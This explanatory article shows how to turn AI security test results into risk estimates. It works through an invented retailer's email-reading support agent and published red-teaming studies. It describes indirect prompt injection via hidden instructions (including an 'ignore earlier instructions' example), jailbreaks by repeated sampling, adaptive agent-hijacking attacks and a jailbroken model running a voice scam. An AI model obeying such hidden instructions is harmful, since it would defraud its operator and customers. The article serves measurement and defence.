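# Translating AI security test results into threat categories, risk tiers and loss estimates

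## What do a security test, a threat category and a risk estimate each tell you?

AI security testing is the practice of attacking an AI system, with its owner's consent, to learn how it fails. Much of this work is called red teaming. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a red team as a group of evaluators who search a system for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse. A red team can adapt its attacks to the system it is testing, unlike a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) uses a similar working definition, structured testing for flaws and vulnerabilities, but notes that the field has no consensus on the scope, structure or assessment criteria of these tests. Two companies can therefore both say they have red-teamed a product after doing quite different work.

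An AI security test produces a list of failures and, often, the percentage of attacks that succeeded. The people who must act on the results usually need something else. Security engineers don't have time to fix every weakness, so they want to know which to fix first. A board wants an estimated loss in money that it can compare with the cost of a fix, while a regulator may ask which recognised kinds of threat the company has considered. Analysts can use test results to produce any of these, but each step adds information or assumptions that the testers did not supply.

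### An invented example

This example uses an online retailer with a customer-support agent. The retailer, the agent and all figures about them are invented. The agent is a large language model (a program trained on text to produce text in reply) connected to other software so that it can read customers' email, look up records and issue refunds.

An attacker can target the retailer's agent without breaking into the retailer's computers. It may be enough to send an ordinary complaint containing hidden instructions, for instance in white text on a white background, which the agent then follows as though they came from its owner. Security researchers use the term "indirect prompt injection" for instructions hidden in material that an AI system reads. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), an account of work at Microsoft, describes the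 same attack on an assistant that summarises email. A scammer's message carries a hidden instruction to ignore earlier instructions and output a malicious link. According to the paper, the attack works because language models often have difficulty distinguishing the system's instructions from the user's data.

The retailer's testers draw up 40 attack goals, each something the owner forbids, such as a refund on an order the sender never placed. They send ten emails for each goal. Each email is one attempt, and the ten attempts at a goal form a campaign. A judge, which may be a person, a written rule or another model, decides whether each attempt succeeded. The judge counts 24 successes in 400 attempts. Ten of the goals have at least one success (5, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1), and the other 30 have none.

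Keeping the counts by goal is useful because success on particular tasks can inform a risk assessment alongside the aggregate. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) drew this lesson from its own experiments on hijacking AI agents, and also concluded that repeated attempts may give more realistic results.

### Five statements about one failure

Suppose the refund on a stranger's order is one of the ten goals the testers reached. People at the retailer can make five different statements about that refund.

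| Statement | Question behind it | Form it takes for the refund attack (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | What happened? | "This email made this version of the agent refund an order that the sender never placed" |
| Threat category | What kind of thing is it? | "Indirect prompt injection" |
| Severity score | How serious is the weakness beside others? | A number from 0 to 10 |
| Risk tier | What do we fix first, and how soon? | A level such as "high", with a deadline for repair |
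| Loss estimate | What may it cost? | A range of dollars per year, with probabilities |

A finding is a recorded case in which a test made an AI system do something its owner forbids, with the conditions under which it happened. By that definition the retailer has 24 findings, though a repair list would more sensibly have ten entries, one per goal. Without the conditions, nobody can repeat the attack or check a repair. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft record the system, the actor whom the testers imitate, the tactics and techniques, the procedure (the steps needed to reproduce the attack), the weakness that made it possible and the impact. The actor may be a scammer or an ordinary user who runs into the failure by accident.

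Putting a finding in a threat category means filing it under an entry in a threat taxonomy, which is a published list of categories for attacks, weaknesses or harms. Where it can, the Microsoft team maps its techniques to MITRE ATT&CK and MITRE ATLAS, two public catalogues of attack methods. ATLAS is specific to AI. The retailer can use the category to find similar cases and, through them, known defences. But the category doesn't show how often an attack happens or how much it costs. For example, if an attacker used a hidden instruction in an email to get a $20 refund and another to steal the whole customer database, both attacks would go under the same technique.

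Severity scores rank weaknesses, and the most familiar is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. NIST states on the National Vulnerability Database's *Vulnerability Metrics* page that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". The database scores only what NIST calls the innate characteristics of a vulnerability, and leaves out an organisation's particular circumstances and threats that change over time. If a vendor announces a weakness but withholds details, NIST assumes the worst case. With no details at all, it gives a score of 10.0, so a 10 can mean either that a flaw is known to be disastrous or that nobody outside the vendor knows anything about it.

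Many organisations base risk tiers on scores, but a tier also determines what the organisation will do. A "critical" rating might require the retailer to switch off refunds until the repair is in place, while a "medium" rating might require a repair in the next release. If both ratings led to the same action, the distinction between them would have no practical effect.

A loss estimate expresses risk in money. The Open Group's *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT), Version 3.0.1*, the standard that sets out the factors of the loss model FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk), defines risk as "the probable frequency and probable magnitude of future loss". Its example of a proper risk statement is a 10% to 20% probability that an earthquake will damage a data centre within the year, with a loss of between $1,000 and $5,000,000. The range is very wide, but it accurately reflects what the analyst knows,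 and experience over one or many years can show it to be wrong.

Loss estimates in money can also be used in arithmetic that scores don't support. A loss of $40,000 is twice a loss of $20,000 in anybody's accounts, but a severity of 8 is not necessarily twice a severity of 4. The glossary of InterPARES Trust, an archival research project, quotes a definition that reserves the word "quantitative" for assessments whose numbers keep their meaning and proportions outside the assessment itself.

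You can't tell from the word "risk" alone which kind of statement someone is making. NIST's glossary entry *risk* collects more than twenty definitions from the agency's own publications and related ones. Most combine the harm an event would do with its likelihood. One covers only the relative impact that an exploited vulnerability would have in a user's environment, not the likelihood, and another is "effect of uncertainty on objectives". A director who hears that a finding is "high risk" would do well to ask whether anybody has estimated how often the harm would occur.

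### Searching for failures and measuring how often they occur

Some testers try to find failures, and others try to measure how often failures occur. The same team often does both under one name and in one report, which causes much confusion. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, observe that red teaming often serves as a kind of "existence proof". It finds examples of bad behaviour, including kinds nobody had thought of, without trying to measure how common they are. Increasingly, though, teams also report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that a judge counted as successful, and use it to make comparisons.

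In a search, testers try whatever they expect to work and change course when it fails. A single success proves that the system can fail in this way under these conditions, provided the judge was right. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, expresses this in terms of odds. If a procedure would produce a false alarm with probability ε, a reproduced failure multiplies the odds that the system is capable of the failure by 1/ε. With a false-alarm probability of 5%, the odds rise twentyfold. This doesn't measure how often the system fails. The retailer's three goals with one success each belong on the list of possible failures as firmly as the goal with five, as long as each success can be reproduced.

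A success rate is a measurement only if someone has defined what it is a rate of. Chouldechova and colleagues ask for a threat model that specifies the criteria for success, a distribution of goals from which the tested goals are sampled, and the conditions under which the attacker works. Without these, a percentage largely reflects the testers' choices. In our invented example, if the testers had dropped the 30 goals that never worked and reported only the remaining ten, the rate would have been four times as high, at 24 successes in 100 attempts instead of 24 in 400, with no change in the agent. Kaur argues more generally that an observed rate depends on the model, the procedure for drawing out the failure, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling, and that a change in any of the last four changes the rate even if the model stays the same.

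A large number of attempts does not make a search for successful attacks a measurement of how often attacks succeed in general. NIST helped to analyse a public competition in which over 400 participants made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. That is enough data to compute success rates, but contestants choose attacks they expect to succeed. The rates describe those contestants and those tasks, and applying them to the strangers who write to a retailer requires a further argument.

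A test that finds no failures can be evidence against common failures, but it is almost no evidence against rare ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that the absence of identified risks does not imply low risk, because red teams often miss bugs, particularly when they have limited access or resources. This is a sound warning but slightly too strong as a general rule, as Kaur's calculation shows. Suppose 520 test prompts produce no harmful answers, and we compare two possible harm rates, one half the other. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, the result shifts the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of about 14, which is substantial evidence. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, the factor is only about 1.3. The calculation assumes roughly independent trials and a fixed scoring rule, and neither assumption holds well for a patient attacker who learns from each refusal.

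The testers made ten attempts per goal, far fewer than 520 prompts. If their emails would achieve a goal 5% of the time, there is about a 60% chance that ten independent attempts would all fail. Some of the retailer's 30 goals with no successes may well be reachable, so the test doesn't show that they are safe.

The Open Group's standard similarly distinguishes possibility, which is binary, from probability, which ranges from impossible to certain. The Open Group holds that executives cannot set priorities effectively from statements of possibility alone. That also seems slightly overstated, because a single reproduced refund on a stranger's order is reason enough to repair the agent if the repair takes an afternoon. When repairs are expensive and compete for the same budget, executives also need to know how often each failure is likely to occur, which a search does not measure.

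### Risk to the operator and risk to others

An attacker may turn the retailer's own agent against it. A company that develops language models also faces the risk that someone may use its model against a third party. In one exercise, the Microsoft team's testers talked a model out of its safety rules, gave it persuasion techniques and connected it to text-to-speech and speech-to-text software, so that it could run an entire scam by talking with the victim. In that scenario, the scam takes money from the victim rather than from the company that operates the model.

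NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, a project to write guidance on AI and cybersecurity, lists the security of AI systems themselves, AI-enabled attacks and AI-enabled defence as separate sources of risk. "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the term now used on the project's page. NIST is reviewing public comments on the draft guidance.

The calculations also differ. To estimate its own exposure, the retailer needs the number of attacks on its agent, the share that succeed and the cost of each success. An estimate of harm to others starts with the attackers. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) uses a scenario in which a cybercrime group attacks a large corporation. Its six components are the number of such groups, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the probabilities of getting through three successive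 stages (entry by deceptive email, working malware, theft or ransom), and the economic damage of a completed attack. The tested model is a tool for the attackers in this scenario, and its contribution is called uplift, the increase in an attacker's success, speed or reach that an AI system provides. The analyst therefore has to estimate what criminals achieve without the model before estimating what they achieve with it. The test results also differ, because they show what a model can do, and Murray and colleagues insist that capabilities are indicators of risk, not measures of it.

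FAIR measures loss from the position of the primary stakeholder, the person or organisation that owns the asset or is accountable for it. Harm to other people counts only when their reaction causes the primary stakeholder a loss. In the Open Group's example, thieves break into a payment processor and consumers then suffer credit fraud. The processor's estimate excludes the consumers' own losses but includes the cost of their lawsuit and of the credit monitoring that the processor buys for them. Similarly, a developer whose model helps to rob a stranger has a loss only to the extent that the stranger, a regulator or the developer's customers make it pay. NIST's fuller definitions of risk also include harm to individuals, other organisations and the nation.

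Both ways of counting are legitimate, but they serve different readers. Both are relevant to the retailer, because an agent that leaks customers' records harms the customers as well as the company. A figure that the finance department computes for the board could be far too low for a regulator concerned with the customers.

### What the owner wants to know

The owner of the support agent wants to know how much these attacks could cost the company in a year and whether a repair would be worth its price. The test provides part of the answer by measuring how readily the agent gave in to these testers' emails, according to this judge's scores.

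The test result doesn't show who would attack. A customer trying a trick from an internet forum would write different emails from an organised fraud ring and persist for a different length of time. The result also doesn't show how often anyone would try, because the testers had planned to send 400 emails. And it doesn't show how much a successful attack would cost the retailer, which would lose the refund, the hours staff spend tracing it, and possibly some customers.

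These gaps can matter more than anything in the test results. Suppose two more invented retailers have the same agent and the same 24 successes in testing. One meets two attackers a year and loses $50 each time an attacker succeeds, while the other meets 200 and loses $5,000 each time. If the attackers are equally skilled, the second company's expected annual loss (the mean loss per year) is 10,000 times the first's. The owner has to look at its own email logs, its fraud records and the experience of similar companies to learn which of the two it resembles.

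## What does an attack success rate measure?

In the retailer's test, 24 of 400 attack emails succeeded, which is 6%. That figure accurately describes the test, but the owner wants to use it to estimate something more general, such as the chance that the next hostile email will work. That estimate can be wrong even if the successes were counted correctly.

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate as an estimate of the attack success probability, α. This probability depends on three things they want a threat model to specify: the success criterion, the distribution of goals, and the attacker's conditions, including the number of tries allowed. Changing any of these means estimating a different α. The test only approximates the first two, using a judge for the criterion and a finite list of goals for the distribution.

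An attack success rate depends on how often attackers pursue each goal, which is easy to overlook. The retailer's testers weighted their 40 goals equally, but fraudsters presumably care more about refunds than about making the agent insult a competitor. Suppose the goal with five successes in ten attempts is getting a refund on a stranger's order. Suppose also that half of all hostile emails pursue that goal and the rest are spread evenly over the other 39 (again, invented figures). The chance that a hostile email works, calculated from the same 400 results, is then about 27%.

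Chouldechova and colleagues set two requirements for comparing two rates. The first, conceptual coherence, is that a comparison of the underlying probabilities would support the conclusion. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate accurately measures its own probability. They liken a failure of coherence to a medical trial that compares three-year survival under the old treatment with two-year survival under the new one, a flaw that a larger sample would not fix.

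### One try or many

Their main example concerns jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to comply with requests it should refuse. Huang and colleagues compared their new jailbreak with an established one on a version of Meta's Llama 2 model and reported success rates of 0.89 and 0.31. For the new method, they sampled eight responses under each of 49 model settings, or 392 responses per prompt. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and the judge ruled on that one. For the established method, they sampled one response per prompt. The 0.89 is therefore roughly the probability that at least one of 392 responses succeeds, while the 0.31 is the probability that a single response does. If each response had only a 1% chance of success, 392 independent responses would include at least one success 98% of the time. The new method may still be better, but we can't tell from these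 two numbers.

Chouldechova and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 49 responses to each prompt under every setting. The success rate of a single response stayed near 0.2 except under the most random settings. The share of prompts with at least one success in 49 rose as the responses became more varied. More randomness reduced the chance of success on many prompts but raised it on others from practically zero to slightly above zero, which is enough to give a good chance of at least one success in 49 tries.

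Repeating an unmodified prompt can succeed about as often as an elaborate attack. Chu and colleagues tested 17 jailbreak methods, allowing each about 50 tries per prompt, and compared them with a baseline of one response to the unmodified prompt. On the smallest Llama 2 chat model, the baseline success rate was 0.31 and the best method reached 0.88. Chouldechova and colleagues then sent the unmodified prompts 50 times each at a high randomness setting and got 0.83. They acknowledge that they used a different judge, so the 0.83 and the 0.88 are not strictly comparable. Still, most of the other methods had scored below 0.6 on Llama 2, so any claim that a method beats plain repetition should be backed by a direct test. These models date from 2023, but retries can raise the attack success rate on any system whose responses vary.

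The retailer's test has the same ambiguity. Its success rate is 6% per attempt (24 of 400) and 25% per goal (10 of 40). The per-attempt rate estimates the chance that one hostile email works. The per-goal rate estimates the chance that an attacker who sends ten emails for one goal succeeds at least once, so it depends on how many emails the attacker sends. If the testers had sent only five of the ten emails for each goal, chosen at random, they would have reached about 19% of the goals on average.

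Readers need the counts for each goal to convert between the success rate per email and the success rate per goal. If every email had a 6% chance of success, a set of ten would include at least one success with probability 1 − 0.94¹⁰, or about 46%, but the test found 25%. The calculation assumes that all goals are equally easy, whereas the retailer's successes were concentrated in a few goals and most goals had none. A loss estimate that confuses the two rates can be wrong by a large factor.

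Whether ten emails count as ten trials depends on how the testers wrote them. Kaur points out that an expert who sends a hundred probes, basing each on the response to the last, has run one trial. A second independent trial would need a different tester, starting afresh with no shared memory. If the retailer's testers rewrote each email after reading the agent's reply, each campaign should count as one trial, so they ran 40. The rest of this section assumes that they wrote all the emails beforehand.

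Published reports are often unclear about units. Kaur found that Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported four harmful cases among 328 prompts. The testers had sampled five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in all, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses. A reader can work out the rate per prompt (about 1.2%, with a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%) but not the rate per response, which is closer to what a user of the product would encounter.

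### Goals that nobody forbids

A rate can also be invalid because the prompts tested as "attacks" are harmless. The 160 prompts of Chu and colleagues were meant to violate the usage policies of large AI companies. In some categories, between 80% and 94% of them succeeded on the first try without a jailbreak, which could mean that the models were very unsafe or that the prompts were harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues read the prompts and found that one in the adult content category requested tips on using adult dating apps. They also compared the ten prompts on political activities with the OpenAI policy probably in force at the time. Complying with one would clearly have violated the policy, complying with two clearly would not, and seven were borderline. Several prompts only asked whether the model was able to do something forbidden.

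The researchers made this classification themselves, and others might classify a few borderline cases differently. But a rate of over 80% on such a list is poor evidence that a model helps with forbidden political work. The retailer would make the same mistake if one of its 40 goals were to extract a returns policy already published on its website.

### Errors by the judge

The second stand-in is the judge. For *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. They then had eight automated judges used in such papers score the same responses. On 520 responses from a Llama 3 model, the success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the judge. A human reader put it at 5.0%.

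The choice of judge could reverse a comparison between models. One judge rated Llama 2 as more vulnerable than Llama 3 (4.4% against 1.9%), another rated it as less vulnerable (3.5% against 7.7%), and the human labels showed little difference (4.2% against 5.0%). Some of the disagreement was over what counts as harm, such as whether an absurd fake news story is harmful. Judges also made errors, as when one flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs. The human labels are a reference point rather than ground truth, because they all came from one person, the paper's first author.

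If we know how often a judge errs, we can correct for it. Let TPR, the true positive rate, be the share of real successes that the judge counts as successes. Let FPR, the false positive rate, be the share of real failures that it wrongly counts as successes. A fraction α of attempts really succeed, and the judge counts TPR of those. The remaining fraction, 1 − α, really fail, and the judge counts FPR of those as well. Adding the two gives the rate we should expect to observe:

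expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Solving for α gives the correction:

α = (observed ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and medical researchers use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test.

Suppose the retailer's judge is a language model with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.02 (both invented). The corrected rate is (0.06 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02), or about 4.5%, which means about 18 of the 400 attempts succeeded. The judge flagged 16 of these and missed two. It also wrongly flagged about eight of the 382 failures. About a third of the reported successes are therefore false, even with an FPR of only 2%, because failures are much more common than successes.

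Wan and colleagues found almost the same pattern in real data. One of their judges, Llama Guard 3, caught 45 of the 48 successes the human reader identified and wrongly flagged 20 of the 992 failures. It therefore produced an attack success rate of 6.25%, compared with 4.6% from the human labels.

Judge error can make the measured rate too low as well as too high. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the raw rate is too high on average when the true rate is below FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR), and too low on average when the true rate is above it. For the retailer's judge, this threshold is about 17%. A judge that misses most successful attacks can hide a serious problem. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) found TPRs (reported as recall) between 0.06 and 0.65 for three general chat models prompted to act as judges. With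 a TPR of 0.06 and no false positives, a system that fails half the time would appear to fail 3% of the time.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of automated judges, uses a simpler correction that multiplies the observed rate by the judge's precision, the share of its reported successes that are real. For the retailer, this gives about 4.1% instead of 4.5%, because it removes the false alarms but doesn't restore the missed successes. The difference is small here but would be very large with Gao's worst judge.

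The accuracy of the correction depends on how well the judge's error rates are measured. People must measure them by labeling a sample of responses, which may be small. Suppose the retailer's staff label 50 real successes, of which the judge catches 45, and 200 real failures, of which it wrongly flags four. These counts give the TPR of 0.90 and FPR of 0.02 used above. The interval that Lee and colleagues recommend, which accounts for the uncertainty in both rates, puts the corrected rate between about 0.9% and 8.3%. If TPR and FPR are close together, the correction divides by a number near zero, and the interval can then widen sharply, according to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026).

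The retailer's own test contains only about 18 real successes, so most of the 50 would have to come from elsewhere, perhaps from tests of an older version of the agent. Using those would assume that the judge makes the same errors on both versions. Chouldechova and colleagues construct an example in which the judge's errors differ between two systems. Both systems fail half the time and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, yet the judge would be expected to report failure rates of 60% and 46%. Their figures imply a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 on the first system, against 0.76 and 0.16 on the second, so equal overall accuracy is not enough to make a comparison fair.

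*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that real judges vary in this way across attacks, models and topics, and that on average they do only slightly better than a coin flip. That average may not hold for ordinary tests, because the people who labelled the responses saw only those that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. Such a sample contains many hard cases, whereas most responses in an ordinary test are plain refusals that any judge should recognise. The audit gives more convincing evidence that attacks which generate many candidate responses also collect false alarms.

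False alarms can inflate the retailer's rate of 25% per goal. With an FPR of 2%, a goal that the agent never fulfils still has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm in ten attempts. If none of the 40 goals were reachable, we would still expect the judge to report about seven of them as reached. The three goals with a single recorded success are especially suspect.

The 24 reported successes are few enough for a person to check by hand, which would remove the false alarms without any formula. Refunds are even easier to check, because the payment records show whether the money went out. Finding the missed successes takes longer because they are among the 376 attempts that the judge counted as failures, and the retailer may have to check only a random sample of those.

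### Chance, and attempts that share a goal

Even with a perfect judge, another 400 emails would give a somewhat different rate. Testers usually express this uncertainty as a 95% interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of repeated tests. For independent attempts, the standard error is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. With a measured rate of p = 0.06 and n = 400 emails, the standard error is 1.19 percentage points. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured rate, from about 3.7% to 8.3%.

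But the retailer's attempts aren't independent, because each goal was tried ten times. In the extreme case, where every goal either always works or never does, the second to tenth emails for each goal would add no information, and the test would effectively contain 40 observations. Treating each goal as one observation accounts for this. The goals' success rates range from 50% for the easiest to zero for 30 of them. The average of the 40 rates is still 6%, and their standard deviation is 12.4 points. Dividing by the square root of 40 gives a standard error of 1.95 points and an interval of about 2.2% to 9.8%.

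The 400 attempts therefore give about as much information as 148 independent ones, and the retailer's standard error is 1.6 times the naive one. An increase of this size is not unusual. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing model evaluations, cites a finding by Miller that standard errors can be more than three times the naive ones when they account for repeated sampling of the same item.

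Sending more emails for the same 40 goals would make the estimate only slightly more precise. If the pattern across goals stayed the same, even an unlimited number of emails would only reduce the margin of error from 3.8 points either way to about 3.2. Spreading the 400 emails across 400 different goals, one each, would reduce it to about 2.3, but the testers would then learn nothing about persistent attackers. The better design depends on which rate the owner needs.

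The wider interval applies if the 40 goals are a sample from a larger population of goals that attackers might pursue. If they were instead a complete list of what the owner cares about, the choice of goals would add no uncertainty and the interval would be about 3.9% to 8.1%, but few owners could claim to have such a list.

| Rate from the same 400 emails (invented) | Estimate | Approximate 95% interval |
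|---|---|---|
| Per attempt, treating attempts as independent | 6% | 3.7% to 8.3% |
| Per attempt, calculated by goal | 6% | 2.2% to 9.8% |
| Per attempt, calculated by goal and corrected for judge error | 4.5% | 0% to 9.4% |
| Per goal, within ten attempts, uncorrected | 25% | 14% to 40% |

The third row combines the variation between goals with the uncertainty in the judge's error rates. Its lower end is zero because, with only 200 labelled failures, the judge's FPR could plausibly be high enough to explain all 24 reported successes. Confirming one success in the payment records would rule out that explanation, which is another reason to check the reported successes by hand.

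### When nothing succeeds

When no attack succeeds, the standard error formula gives zero, which misleadingly suggests perfect certainty. A better approach is to find the highest true rate that would still produce no successes at least 5% of the time. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is very close to 3. The resulting rule of three states that after zero successes in n independent attempts, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

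For example, Kaur calculates that zero harmful responses to 520 prompts puts the upper limit at 0.57%, or about one in 174. If the retailer's agent had resisted all 400 emails, the rule would give an upper limit of 0.75% per attempt, provided the attempts were independent. If the goals were independent but the attempts at each goal were not, the retailer could say that fewer than about 7.5% of such goals are reachable within ten attempts. The test's design supports only this second, much weaker statement.

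The rule needs a reasonably large n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends it for samples of more than 30. For one of the retailer's goals with no success in ten attempts, the exact calculation gives an upper limit of 26%, while 3/n gives 30%. It would be a mistake to pool the 30 goals without successes and report zero in 300 attempts, for a limit of 1%. The analyst would have picked those goals because they had no successes, and left out any goal where an attack happened to succeed.

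The medical guide also includes a question about how thoroughly the researchers looked for adverse effects. For an AI test, the answer depends partly on the judge's TPR. If the judge catches 90% of real successes, the limit for zero in 400 rises from 0.75% to 0.83%. If it catches 6%, like the worst of Gao's judges, the limit rises to 12.5%. These limits apply to emails like the ones in the test and may not hold for the emails that strangers send.

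### What a report needs for its rate to be reusable

Few reports contain enough information for these calculations. In a preliminary review of nine public documents about leading AI models, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numerator and denominator for a harm rate, and none that described how much the trials depended on one another. Yet testers have nearly all of this information when they finish a test. The list below draws on recommendations from Kaur, Chouldechova and colleagues, and Wan and colleagues.

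| Field | Retailer's entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| System | Version of the agent, its instructions, its settings and the tools it can use |
| Success criterion | The agent completes the forbidden action, such as issuing the refund; an offer to do so doesn't count |
| Goals and their source | 40 goals, listed in full, from the owner's rules; equal weights; no sampling from real attacks |
| Attacker's conditions | An outsider who can only send email; ten emails per goal, all written beforehand |
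| Counts and units | 24 of 400 attempts; 10 of 40 goals within ten attempts; successes for each goal |
| Judge | A language model, with its version, its prompt and the score at which it declares success |
| Judge's errors | 45 of 50 real successes caught; 4 of 200 real failures flagged; who labelled them and where they came from |
| Rate and interval | 6% observed, 2.2% to 9.8% by goal; 4.5% after correction, 0% to 9.4% |
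| Goals with no success | 30 goals, each with zero in ten attempts and an upper limit of 26% before allowing for missed successes |

An attack success rate depends on the minimum score that counts as a success. Wan and colleagues had one judge rate responses from 1 to 5. The rate was 4.6% when they counted ratings of 3 or more as successes, and 1.3% when they counted only ratings of 5.

A report that can add only one thing to the headline percentage should give the number of attempts and successes for each goal. Readers can use these counts to calculate the other rates and their intervals.

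## When does a test result hold for a deployed system?

The retailer's rate of 6% per email, the interval around it and the counts for each goal describe the test. To use them as a forecast for the live agent, the retailer must assume that real attackers resemble the testers, that repeated attempts are independent, that the system stays as it was when tested, and that a successful attack leads to a loss. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, warn that a whole safety assessment may become invalid when its assumptions fail, and that assessors often don't write them down, so nobody can check them. The retailer can check all four at least partly, mostly from its own logs.

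### Attackers and testers

Testers often know more than real attackers do. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on the public competition whose results NIST helped to analyse. Contestants saw the whole conversation up to the point where the agent would read their text, and they knew the exact action they had to trigger. A stranger writing to the retailer would have to guess both. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% depending on the model. The paper therefore treats these rates as an upper bound on vulnerability to a single hidden message, not as real-world frequencies.

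Anthropic gives a similar warning in its system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), the company's published report on the model's tests. Anthropic calls its threat model "deliberately permissive". The attacker optimises directly against the test scenarios and gets many tries at each, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know the target system and risks detection with every try.

"Upper bound" seems too strong for the retailer, though. The competition's rates average over everyone who entered, and Dziemian and colleagues report that a few skilled people disproportionately influenced the results. An expert's rate could be well above the average. Contestants also had a single message each time, while a customer can read the agent's answer and write back. Attackers also copy each other. One contestant produced 63 nearly identical successful attacks across 21 of the 41 scenarios and nine models.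 Once a template like that circulates, people with no skill can use it, and the average from earlier attempts no longer describes their success rate.

Tests can also use attackers who are too weak, and defences that pass fixed tests often do worse against attackers who adapt. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) within NIST, describes experiments with AgentDojo. This is an open-source set of simulated settings in which an agent doing an ordinary task comes across hidden instructions. The agent ran on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that was among the most resistant models of its day, and the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. The institute's staff then worked with the UK's AI Security Institute to develop attacks for this model on a random subset of tasks,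 and tried them on tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings they weren't designed for.

A fraudster may also ignore the AI. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, argue that attackers exploit the weakest part of a system, whether or not it involves AI, so a team that attacks only the AI component isn't imitating a real adversary. At the retailer, someone might find it easier to take over a customer's email account and ask for a refund. The owner can't learn anything about that risk from the 400 test emails.

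The best check is to compare the test emails with real ones. Suppose staff find 50 hostile emails in last year's logs, replay them against a copy of the agent, and see two succeed (invented figures). The success rate is 4%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.5% to 14%, which is consistent with the testers' 6%. The goals and methods in those 50 emails may be more useful than the rate, because they show whether the testers tried the kinds of attack that real attackers use. However, the sample contains only attacks that somebody recognised, so it probably misses those that succeeded unnoticed.

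### Repeated attempts

If each email had a 6% chance of success and all goals were equally easy, ten independent emails per goal would reach 46% of the goals, but the testers reached 25%. The emails for a given goal may still have been independent, because differences in difficulty between goals can produce a gap like this on their own.

If an attacker has two goals, each with a 6% chance of success per email, the chance of reaching each one in ten tries is 46%. If one goal has a 12% chance and the other none, the average per email is still 6%, but the chances over ten tries become 72% and zero, which average 36%. The average falls because extra tries at the easy goal mostly come after the attacker has already succeeded, and extra tries at the impossible one achieve nothing. For a given average rate per attempt, uneven chances therefore always reduce the share of goals reached.

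Published results show the same pattern. CAISI tried five hijacking tasks 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results after one, ten and 100 attempts on a benchmark by Gray Swan, the security company that hosted the competition. Anthropic's system cards for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) and Opus 5 (July 2026) report tests with ten or 200 attempts per scenario. The table compares these results with those the independence formula predicts from the success rate per attempt.

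| Test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Predicted share reached | Observed share reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five tasks | 57% | 25 | almost 100% | 80% |
| Gray Swan, Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Gray Swan, Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.6 operating a computer | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.8 using a browser | 31.5% | 10 | 98% | 63% (81 of 129) |
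| Anthropic, Opus 5 operating a computer | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7% (1 of 14) |

In the two rows for Opus 4.5, the formula is nearly right at ten attempts but badly wrong at 100, so checking it on a short series can be misleading. For Opus 4.6, the attacker could use earlier attempts to refine later ones, which should raise the share reached, yet the share was still well below the prediction. Differences between scenarios evidently had a larger effect than whatever the attacker learned.

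The success rate per attempt doesn't show how many scenarios are vulnerable. In the computer test, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 0.54% of 2,800 attempts, or about 15 times, all in the same scenario. In coding tasks, the rate was almost the same, 0.56%, but attacks succeeded at least once in 13 of 40 scenarios. A developer could try to repair the one weak scenario in the computer test, but the coding weaknesses are spread over about a third of the scenarios.

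Deployment adds other kinds of dependence. The retailer might block a sender after the third strange email, so the remaining seven attempts never happen. But an attacker who finds an email that works will send it again. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks against the same models, many failed, but the success rate on the Claude and GPT models was still at least 50%. That is far above the rate for a fresh attempt, so an owner who has just seen one success should expect more.

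### Rare failures and thousands of attempts

For a long series of attempts, the estimate depends almost entirely on the goals the testers never reached. Suppose each of the ten goals they did reach has a 24% chance of success per email, which is the average for those ten, and consider three assumptions about the other 30.

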